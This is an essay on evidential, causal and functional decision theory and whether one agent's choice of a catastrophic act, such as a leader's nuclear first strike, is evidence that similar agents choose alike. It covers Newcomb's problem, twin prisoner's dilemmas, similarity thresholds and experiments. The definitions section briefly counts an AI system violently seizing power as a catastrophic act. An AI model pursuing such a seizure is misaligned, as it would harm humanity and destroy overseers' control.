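# Evidential decision theory and catastrophic acts: one agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents choose

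## Judging a choice by its effects or by what it reveals

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Someone who follows it considers everything the act would be evidence for, including things the act could not influence. Someone who follows its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), considers only the act's expected effects. Philosophers have argued over the two for about fifty years, mostly with examples about boxes of money. The same disagreement arises over acts such as a nuclear first strike, where one leader's choice may be evidence of what others with similar powers and reasons are choosing.

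Suppose a head of government commands a nuclear arsenal and faces a rival state that also has one. She does not want war, but she has studied the intelligence and concluded that war is coming anyway, that it will be worse the later it starts, and that a surprise attack now would kill fewer people than waiting. Then she thinks about the rival state's leader. His career was much like hers, his briefings mirror hers, and he learned deterrence from the same books. If this reasoning leads her to launch, it may well lead him to launch too. Even if neither side could detect the other's missiles in time to react, so that her launch could not cause his, it would still be evidence of his. Should her decision take into account what it would mean if everyone like her reached the same conclusion?

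People have made such cases in earnest. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a US defence paper, attributes to Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others the argument for a preventive war against Stalin's Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, though what Russell recommended remains in dispute. In moral theory, critics of negative utilitarianism, roughly the view that morality is about reducing suffering, object that it would require anyone able to kill everyone to do so. Knutsson (2017) calls this the most common argument against the view.

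A catastrophic act here means an act that does very large and irreversible harm, carried out by an agent that expects it to be worthwhile by its own aims. The harm need not be human extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that a definition based on extinction leaves out other outcomes that would be similarly bad. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter on people who might want to destroy the world, distinguishes the aim of extinction from the aims of killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and starting a global war. An attempt at any of these would count as a catastrophic act, and so would an AI system violently and permanently seizing power.

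The clause about the agent's own aims excludes accidents and agents whom ordinary prudence already restrains. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives North Korea as an example: its leaders may dream of world domination, but an all-out nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter and crop failures that would weaken their control of any large territory. A regime that sees this doesn't need a theory about correlated choices to hold back. The harder case is an agent like the head of government above, whose ordinary calculation favours the catastrophic act.

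### Two ways to calculate expected utility

Under both theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying will spoil her week whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a fixed fact when studying makes it more likely. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Suppose also that passing after studying is worth 1 to her, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. Then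 studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The percentages in this sum are conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A. In the student's case, this probability reflects the effect of studying, but conditional probabilities do not always reflect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second becomes more probable because the first toss is evidence about the coin's bias, not because it influences the second toss.

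EDT uses conditional probabilities whatever their source. CDT replaces them with probabilities of what would happen if the agent performed the act:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A, S)

A is the act, and S ranges over the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. Σ means a sum over all these states. The utility of doing A in state S is u(A, S), and P is the agent's degree of belief. A □→ S means "if the agent did A, S would be the case". When the agent cannot influence S, the probability of that conditional is P(S) for every act. The letters V and U come from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in achieving the agent's goals.

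In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Sjölander (2026) contrasts the average result among people who do A with the average result if someone intervened to make everyone do A. Both averages reflect what A does to people, but the first also reflects what kind of people do A. EDT judges A by the agent's estimate of the first average, and CDT by her estimate of the second.

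### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the formulas disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both.

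| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. If the agent takes one box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so EDT values that act at 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. If the agent takes both, the box is only 1% likely to be full, so EDT values that act at 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore favors taking one box.

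On CDT, the box is already full or already empty, and neither act can change its contents. The agent's probability that it is full, p, is therefore the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. Taking both dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every state of the world.

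The student's dominance argument was bad because studying affects her result. The argument doesn't have that flaw in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a friend who has looked inside the box and wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so she seems to have no reason not to follow it.

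Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the other side's view that an agent who wants to know how much she would get from an act should look only at the worlds in which she performs it. The probability that the box is full in those worlds is the probability conditional on her act, which is 1% if she takes both boxes.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

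Replacing the predictor with another person may make the problem seem less fanciful. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, each of whom must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They cannot communicate, and neither choice influences the other, but both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

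An evidential reasoner compares the two outcomes in which the twins choose alike. If she cooperates, her twin almost certainly has too, and she gets $1,000,000; if she defects, she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. A causal reasoner assigns a probability q to her twin's cooperating and holds it fixed across her options. Her expected payoff is then $1,000,000q if she cooperates and $1,000,000q + $1,000 if she defects, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 each would have received if both had cooperated.

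(Yudkowsky and Soares side with cooperation but reject the evidential route to it. On their functional decision theory, or FDT, one should choose as if fixing the output of a decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. The twins run the same procedure, so the agent asks what it had better conclude in both rooms.)

This dilemma has the same numbers as Newcomb's problem, with the table's columns relabeled "twin cooperates" and "twin defects". David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

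Lewis described each prisoner's situation in three statements. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. She gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the first two statements are the same, but she gets the million if and only if someone predicted that she would leave her thousand.

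Lewis then dropped the features of the prediction that the puzzle does not need. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to believe it or even think of it as a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could warrant one. The best such process is simulation, in which someone makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of her predicament and watches what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

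Lewis showed that EDT can favour leaving the thousand even if the other prisoner is a poor replica of her. It does so when the average of two probabilities, that he matches her if she takes the thousand and that he matches her if she leaves it, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Since r is 0.001 here, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Equivalently, the probability that he cooperates must be more than 0.1 percentage points higher given that she cooperates than given that she defects.

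The threshold is this low because the prizes are so unequal. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. With a partner who is 80% likely to match, silence carries an expected sentence of 2.4 years and confession 4, so EDT still favours silence. But on these terms it does so only if the chance of a match exceeds two in three. Below the threshold in any such case, both theories recommend defecting, as Lewis noted. How alike two people must be for EDT to favour cooperation, and in what respects, therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the people.

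Lewis thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they were certain to decide alike. A prisoner's choice has no effect on whether she gets her million, and defecting gets her an extra thousand. He held that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma express the same opinion, as do taking one box and cooperating.

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so clever, they are not rich. Two years later Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He admitted with regret that this would not move anyone who did not already accept CDT. On EDT, a choice is rational if the agent confidently expects it to come with a large enough reward, so a one-boxer can never agree that a predictor has openly arranged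 to reward irrationality. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Sjölander makes a related complaint, that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

Philosophers remain divided, with 39.0% of professional philosophers taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one in a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, attributes the lack of consensus to a failure to imagine the problem concretely. He thinks taking both boxes is plainly correct when the predictor is realistic, meaning that it uses statistical patterns and is right often enough for the theories to conflict. He also favours defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. He makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which he thinks would require simulating the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether she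 was the original or the simulation. Her choice might therefore determine whether the box is filled, so even CDT would favour taking one box.

Lewis thought prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", and the two leaders deciding whether to launch their missiles might be in one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the head of government should consider what her strike would cause, given her best estimate of what her rival is doing, which her choice doesn't affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should revise that estimate for each option, and if the two leaders are alike enough, her launching would be evidence that he is launching too. Causal theorists call choosing on this basis "managing the news".

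The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma guarantee that each prisoner is better off if the other cooperates. An agent considering a catastrophic act may not be better off if similar agents refrain. Depending on her aims, a similar agent's matching act might ruin what she hopes to achieve, make no difference, or even help. So even someone who accepts the evidential reasoning can't assume that it counts against every catastrophic act, as it counts against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

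## What makes one agent's choice evidence about another's

The head of government can treat her own launch as evidence of her rival's only if something connects the two decisions. Neither decision causes the other, but the two leaders have had similar careers and briefings and have read the same books. Writers on the subject have given four accounts of how such similarity makes one choice evidence about another. It may simply make the choices tend to coincide, lead both people through the same reasoning, give them similar natures, or mean that they run the same decision procedure.

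### Statistical likeness

EDT sets the weakest condition for one agent's choice to be evidence about another's. The second agent need only be more likely to act if the first acts than if the first refrains, for whatever reason. The evidential weight of the first agent's choice, δ, is the difference between those two probabilities. If the second agent has a 50% chance of launching given that the first launches and a 20% chance given that the first refrains, δ is 0.3. If the two choose independently, δ is zero.

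Election forecasters rely on this kind of similarity. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) imagines that Belknap County in New Hampshire and Modoc County in California have voted in much the same way over many national elections. Neither county influences the other, but their electorates are similar, so similar pressures produce similar results. A television network can forecast a national result from early returns in a few towns for the same reason. An agent can likewise treat her own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose.

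She could also estimate the link from data. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that someone who follows EDT only has to watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they did and how they fared. Someone who follows CDT would ideally want an experiment that assigned the choices at random.

On this account, even a stranger's choice can be correlated with one's own. Suppose an agent has no idea how often people cooperate in some dilemma and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next person cooperates is 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects, so δ is 1/3. Her choice is evidence because she doesn't know how people generally behave, so it becomes weaker evidence as she learns. Once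 she has seen n other people choose, δ falls to 1/(n + 3), which is a tenth after seven people and about a thousandth after a thousand.

### Common reasoning

Hofstadter thought that rational agents are more closely connected than voters are. If two children in different counties both divide 507 by 13 correctly, both will write 39. Likewise, he argued that if there is a rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma, it must be the same for everyone, so either all rational players will cooperate or all will defect. A player who sees this only has to ask which of those two outcomes she would prefer.

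Superrationality is the idea that rational agents in a symmetric situation will reach the same answer and should take this into account when they choose. Each agent must be rational, believe that the others are rational, believe that the others believe this of everyone else, and so on. The situation must also look the same to all of them, and their choices must depend only on reasoning.

Hofstadter thinks it makes no difference whether the others have already chosen. He imagines a pile of sealed envelopes holding other people's answers to a division problem. Someone who first gets 49 and then corrects it to 39 changes her mind about what the envelopes held all along, without supposing that the numbers in them have just changed. He thinks a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise her view of the other players' choices in the same way.

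The arithmetic analogy shows that rational players will choose alike, but not which choice they will make. Lewis held that two prisoners who were certain to decide alike should both defect. To conclude that players should cooperate, Hofstadter must also assume that a player should compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, and a causal theorist rejects that comparison. The comparison is also odd on Hofstadter's own terms. He concedes that "choice" is a misleading word here, since a child works out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer. But if reason dictates cooperation, then it is as impossible for all rational players to defect as it is for 507 divided by 13 to be 49, so one of the two outcomes being compared could not happen.

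### Likeness of nature

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagines crossing a plain to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He puts out a hand and feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and he has touched his double's hand. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills one too.

By throwing his own stone, Leslie can make certain that the second bird dies, though he does not claim to cause its death. Similarly, when he and his double run from a snake, each runs because of his own fear. Leslie calls ensuring that a similar agent acts as one does, without causing it, quasi-causation. It works in both directions, so the double equally quasi-causes Leslie's throw.

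The link depends on the two agents having similar natures, so matching behaviour isn't enough. If one man swallows twenty aspirins to cure himself and another swallows twenty to kill himself, neither quasi-causes the other to do it. An act also doesn't quasi-cause the shared nature that produced it. Suppose a gene disposes people to smoke and also gives them a fatal disease. A woman's smoking might tend to ensure that her identical twin smokes, but Leslie denies that it would tend to ensure that her twin falls ill. Conditional probabilities alone don't distinguish these two relations.

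Quasi-causation comes in degrees. Leslie compares two computers that each get his choices wrong 8% of the time, one because its electricity supply is irregular and the other because its model of him is crude. He sees no reason to treat them differently when deciding what to do. The agents also do not need identical brains. Two bows can shoot arrows at nearly the same speed even if the grain of their wood differs, and Leslie thinks that military academies around the world turn out people who behave remarkably alike. His example is colonels who each refuse the same disgusting order without being in contact with one another. The two leaders, with their shared training in deterrence, would be another example.

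His case for treating quasi-causation like causation rests mainly on these stories. He says himself that people need to be willing to imagine them vividly. Someone who agrees with Lewis can imagine the double vividly and still say that only one of the two deaths is the thrower's doing.

### Running the same procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link in functional decision theory (FDT) by comparing it to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If both work, they will show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. Neither display influences the other, but both depend on the same fact about addition. This relation, called subjunctive dependence, holds between two systems when they compute the same function. It doesn't hold between the colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the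 colour of the one in Tokyo.

Agents' choices can also be linked without a shared history. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic separately, their calculators would still give the same answers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species might arrive separately at the same decision theory, and their choices would then be linked in the same way.

MacDermott and colleagues show how this differs from the two older theories. With the agent's observations omitted, an agent following each theory picks the option with the highest value of:

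EDT: E[U | D = d]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

E[U | ...] is expected utility, D is the agent's decision and D̃ is the rule that produces it. "D = d" means learning that she decides on d. "do(D = d)" means that an outside intervention sets her decision to d, which changes the decision's effects but not its causes.

MacDermott and colleagues consider a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the two players are programs with the same source code. Someone could intervene on the physical compiled code on one machine, which would change one player's rule, or imagine changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which would change both. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a kind of causal decision theory (CDT) that evaluates rules instead of acts and uses this second, "logical" notion of causation.

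### Exact copies, near copies and strangers

The four accounts give similar verdicts on an exact copy in identical circumstances, but not on other agents.

| What links the choices | Exact copy | Near copy | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical likeness | The two almost always match | As strong as the expected rate of matching | Some link while the general rate of cooperation is unknown |
| Common reasoning | They match if reasoning decides the matter | They match if both still reason correctly and know it | A rational stranger is as good as a twin |
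| Likeness of nature | A match is certain in a deterministic world | A tendency to match | A faint tendency, from traits most people share |
| Same procedure | They match as a matter of logic, barring malfunction | Unsettled | No link unless the stranger computes the same function |

Common reasoning gives the most surprising matches, since two strangers on different continents will choose alike if both are superrational. Exact copies will match even when they act on a whim and no reasoning connects them. Functional decision theory (FDT) has difficulty with near copies. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect model's output still depends on the agent's decision, though less strongly, just as two calculators must agree when neither makes an error.

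A near copy of an agent may correctly compute a slightly different function, rather than make errors in computing the same one. Suppose another program gives the same answer as the agent's on 99 problems in 100. If she follows EDT and knows nothing else relevant to the present problem, she can assign a 99% chance to a match and calculate the expected utility of each option. If she follows FDT, she needs to know whether the other program would have answered differently if hers had. She can't infer this from the 99% match rate, because two programs can reach the same answers by unrelated routes.

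To answer the question, she must also suppose something impossible. A function's output is logically necessary, so imagining a different output is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfying account of how to reason from such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven claims that may turn out to be impossible, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them.

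In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal, objects that it does not explain how to compute the probabilities the theory needs. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

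He also asks what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that her decision function had given a different answer to one problem, such as whether it would still give the same answers to others. Near copies raise the same difficulty, since she must decide which other functions would have changed along with hers. Schwarz wonders why she should not suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. That would avoid supposing something impossible, but she would still need to know how far another agent's kind varies with her own.

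Functional decision theory (FDT) does not yet give the head of government a way to work out how much her rival's choice depends on hers. This gap matters little for exact copies, but two human beings are near copies at best. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she needs only two conditional probabilities, though her estimates of them may be rough.

### How alike two agents must be

How high the chance of a match must be depends on the payoffs. In the usual notation for a prisoner's dilemma, T is the payoff for defecting when the other player cooperates, R is the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating when the other defects. T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and suppose it is the same whichever choice she makes. Then the expected payoffs under EDT are:

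Cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S

Defecting: pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating is worth more when p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S), and rearranging gives the similarity threshold:

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

R − P is how much more an agent gets when both cooperate than when both defect. T − S is how much more the defector gets than the cooperator when their choices differ. In any prisoner's dilemma T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half. Hofstadter used payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, which give a threshold of 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. The payoffs in the million-dollar version give 1,001,000/2,000,000, which is Lewis's 0.5005. Leslie reduces the reward for confessing to one extra minute of freedom, against a million minutes for mutual silence, which gives 1,000,001/2,000,000, or 0.5000005.

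In Lewis's and Leslie's versions, defecting adds the same small bonus whatever the other player does. Cooperating gives up that bonus but raises the probability of the large prize by δ, so it is worth doing if δ times the prize exceeds the bonus. δ must therefore exceed one in a thousand for Lewis's payoffs and one in a million for Leslie's. A large prize makes faint similarity matter, just as it can be worth paying a small premium to insure a house against an unlikely fire.

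The agent who knew nothing about how often people cooperate had a 2/3 chance of matching a stranger. This is just below the 5/7 needed to justify cooperating on Hofstadter's payoffs, so she should defect. On Lewis's payoffs, she should cooperate until she has watched roughly a thousand other people choose.

The threshold can mislead if the chance of a match depends on which choice she makes. Suppose 30% of people cooperate, and her choice is unrelated to whether the other player does. The two players will then match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), usually because both defect. That is well above 0.5005, yet her choice is no evidence about the other player's, and EDT favours defecting. EDT's recommendation depends on how much more often cooperators' partners cooperate than defectors' partners do, and players can match often even when there is no such difference.

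### What experiments with people show

In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and offered them a prisoner's dilemma with real money. Each was to reply, without consulting anyone, with one letter, C or D, which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. If all cooperated, each would get $57, and if all defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter told them they were all about equally bright, and he hoped a majority would see that they would reason alike. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

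Most of his friends reasoned as Lewis would have. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation does in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single game. Some of those who cooperated did so for reasons unrelated to superrationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Hofstadter that he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sells it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin. They made the same choice but, like Leslie's two men with their aspirins, did not reach it through common reasoning.

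Statistical similarity was a better basis for prediction. The first seven replies were five for defecting and two for cooperating, which extrapolated to a final result of about 14 to 6. Scott Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical and predicted six or seven cooperators. He was right about the others, but he defected himself. He used his own inclinations to estimate how many people would cooperate, then treated that number as fixed whatever he chose.

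The result does not show how much evidence each friend's final choice gave about the others'. With fourteen defectors and six cooperators, 56% of the possible pairs matched, about what independent choices at those rates would produce. To measure the correlation, an experimenter would need many pairs of people, some more alike than others, and would compare how often the partners of cooperators and the partners of defectors cooperated.

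The psychologist Ilan Fischer has studied pairs, mainly to find out when people cooperate. His theory of subjective expected relative similarity holds that people cooperate when they think the chance that the other person will choose as they do exceeds the threshold derived above. In one test, experimenters led 215 undergraduates to see their partner as more or less similar to themselves, then had them play games with a threshold of 0.63 or 0.8. At the lower threshold, 59% cooperated with a similar partner and 33% with a dissimilar one. At the higher threshold, the figures were 34% and 25%.

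In a later experiment, 504 students sat in pairs and guessed whether sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. They saw half of each other's guesses, then went to separate cubicles and played a single game. Among those who played a prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% cooperated when the threshold was 0.61 and 43.5% when it was 0.83. Of those who rated their partner as similar to themselves, 64.5% cooperated, against 46.8% of the rest. But the students gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have decided to cooperate and then assumed their partner thought as they did. Psychologists call the habit of expecting others to be like oneself social projection.

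*The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis, tested Fischer's theory with photographs of faces. In each of 54 trials, participants said how likely they would be to cooperate with the person pictured. They were more willing to cooperate with people who looked similar to them, even after the analysis controlled for how trustworthy the faces looked. They were also more willing when the threshold was low. If people compare similarity with the threshold, the effect of similarity should depend on the threshold, but it did not. Participants seem to respond to both without comparing them.

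Experiments on coordination also suggest that people use similarity to guess what others will do. Participants chose between a safe payoff and a risky one that depended on a partner's choice, and knew whether that partner had chosen the same three words to describe themselves. With a similar partner, they took the risk more often in games where it paid off if both took it, and less often in games where it paid off if only one did. They may have thought a similar partner was inclined to make the same choice, though wanting to be kind to someone similar could produce the same pattern.

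These experiments are evidence about how alike people believe they are and how they act on that belief. They don't show how much more often a cooperator's partner cooperates than a defector's does. On Hofstadter's payoffs, if a partner is equally likely to match either choice, that difference would have to exceed 43 percentage points for evidential decision theory to recommend cooperating, and none of the results gives reason to expect so large a difference among strangers. On Lewis's payoffs, a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Leslie, discussing his one-minute version, says it would be "science fiction" to declare that no such correlation could exist. That is plausible, but no experiment of this size could detect so small a correlation, and anyone who relies on one is relying on a guess about human nature.

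### Voting, and evidence about opponents

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some believed that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others believed the opposite. The students tended to change their tolerance in the direction they believed was a sign of a healthy heart.

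In the second experiment, students read about an imaginary election. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters voted in greater numbers, and others that it would depend on voters who belonged to neither party. A single vote had the same effect in both cases, but more of the first group intended to vote. For them, voting could be a sign that people like them were voting too. On Leslie's account, the two experiments differ because voting might quasi-cause similar people to vote, while keeping one's arm in the water cannot even quasi-cause a healthy heart.

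Leslie discusses such a case, in which he supports the Democrats and expects them to win easily, so one more vote will make no difference. Then he imagines that every other Democrat is exactly like him in everything that influences whether people vote. If he stayed at home, the party would lose one vote causally and tens of millions quasi-causally. Real Democrats are only somewhat like him, but he thinks even a very slight tendency to act alike, spread over millions of people, could make his vote responsible for ten, a hundred or a thousand others. Every other voter can make the same claim about the same votes, so adding the claims together would be a mistake.

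He then notices that his reasoning applies to Republicans too. Some of them are also reluctant to get out of bed, and if his getting up is evidence that other reluctant people are getting up, some of those people will vote Republican. Suppose each party has 40 million supporters, and his voting raises each fellow Democrat's probability of voting by ten in a million and each Republican's by eight in a million. He should then expect 400 more Democratic votes and 320 more Republican ones, a net gain of only 80. If the two probabilities rose equally, his vote would be evidence of higher turnout but not of a net gain for his party.

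Leslie expects to come out ahead because he is probably more like other Democrats than like Republicans. Whether he does depends on why he votes. If he votes out of devotion to the party, his vote is evidence mostly about people who share that devotion, but if he votes because he is conscientious, it is evidence about conscientious people in both parties. Likewise, if the head of government launches because she believes that war is coming and that whoever strikes first will lose less, her reason doesn't depend on which country she leads, and her rival could share it.

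## When the evidence disappears, and whether it should count

The head of government's launch is evidence about her rival only if she could learn something new from it. By the time she gives the order, she knows that she expects war, that she finds the case for striking first persuasive, and that her rival has had much the same training. If those facts cover everything the two leaders have in common, she can infer nothing more about him from her final choice. She should then make the same choice under EDT as under CDT.

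### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers worked this out with a medical example in which smoking doesn't cause cancer. Smokers get cancer more often only because a gene (a lesion, in some versions) disposes people to smoke and separately causes cancer. An agent would slightly prefer to smoke and very much wants to avoid cancer. If she smokes, she is more likely to have the gene, so EDT seems to tell her to abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't protect her. Schwarz says almost everyone agrees that this advice is wrong, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the evidentialist Arif Ahmed.

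Evidentialists usually answer with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Presumably the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, and an agent can tell whether she has that urge. If she does, the urge is already evidence that she has the gene. Among people with the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who resist, so smoking would give her no further evidence of the gene, and EDT permits it.

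An act A stops being evidence about a state S when a known fact T screens off S from A, which means that P(S | A and T) = P(S | T) in the notation of Huttegger (2023), *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

The same thing can happen with the two leaders. Suppose that in half of all such pairs both leaders are hawkish, that in the other half neither is, and that nothing else connects their choices. The head of government launches with a probability of 90% if she is hawkish and 10% if she isn't. Her rival launches with a probability of 75% if hawkish and 25% if not.

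If she doesn't know her own temperament and she launches, there is a 90% chance that both of them are hawkish. The probability that he launches is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. If she refrains, that probability is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3.

| What she knows about herself | He launches, given that she launches | He launches, given that she refrains | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her temperament | 70% | 30% | 0.4 |
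| She is hawkish | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| She is not hawkish | 25% | 25% | 0 |

A head of government who discovers that she is hawkish should raise her estimate that her rival will launch from 50% to 75%. The estimate then stays at 75% whether she launches or refrains.

### What the final choice would add

Someone seriously considering a catastrophic act has already learned that a person with her training can find the argument for it convincing, and that ordinary revulsion may not be enough to make such a person dismiss it. She should therefore think it more likely that others like her have also seriously considered it. She should think so even if she decides against the act, and a causal decision theorist would agree.

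Only the last step might still provide evidence. Suppose two leaders both find the case for launching persuasive, both have noticed how alike they are, and each is only two percentage points more likely to launch if the other does. Then δ has fallen from 0.4 to 0.02. That is far too small to matter on Hofstadter's payoffs, where δ must exceed about 0.43, but it is twenty times what EDT requires on Lewis's, where δ need only exceed 0.001. An agent who uses the raw resemblance between herself and others, without accounting for what she already knows, will overstate the case for restraint.

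DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that most supposed everyday Newcomb problems aren't real ones, for this reason. He is responding to Nate Soares's claim that such problems are everywhere because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. One of Soares's examples is a job candidate whose demeanour affects both how boldly she behaves and how much the interviewer likes her. DiGiovanni replies that if she resolves beforehand to be bold, the resolution improves her manner, which is ordinary causation. If she doesn't, and is already coming across as shy, a sudden bold answer can't cancel the impression she has made. She also knows why she is giving that answer, so she can't take it as a sign that she came in looking confident.

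In another example, an untrustworthy person may betray others and may also have facial expressions that put them on their guard. DiGiovanni suggests that seriously considering the betrayal produces the expression. By the time the person is deciding whether to betray them, the expression has already put the others on their guard, and behaving well now is no evidence that it hasn't.

He assumes only that people have enough insight into their motives to remove the part of the correlation that would have changed their decision. He also sets aside correlations too weak to guide action. That is reasonable for job interviews, but weaker correlations can guide action when the stakes are higher, and the stakes of a catastrophic act are enormous. So his conclusion about everyday life doesn't settle the head of government's case.

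DiGiovanni also points out, in discussing bargaining between AI systems, that two agents who use the same decision theory may still model their problem differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts. The same is true of people, so even if the head of government learned that her rival also follows EDT, she couldn't conclude that he will decide as she does.

### When deliberation is what the agents share

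The tickle defence works best when a decision follows from an earlier urge. But two people may also resemble each other in how they think a problem through. The head of government may know that she and her rival are both hawkish and still not know whether either will hold back on realising that the other is reasoning the same way. That depends on deliberation she hasn't finished. If he is going through the same steps, her conclusion is evidence about his, and she can't have that evidence until she reaches it.

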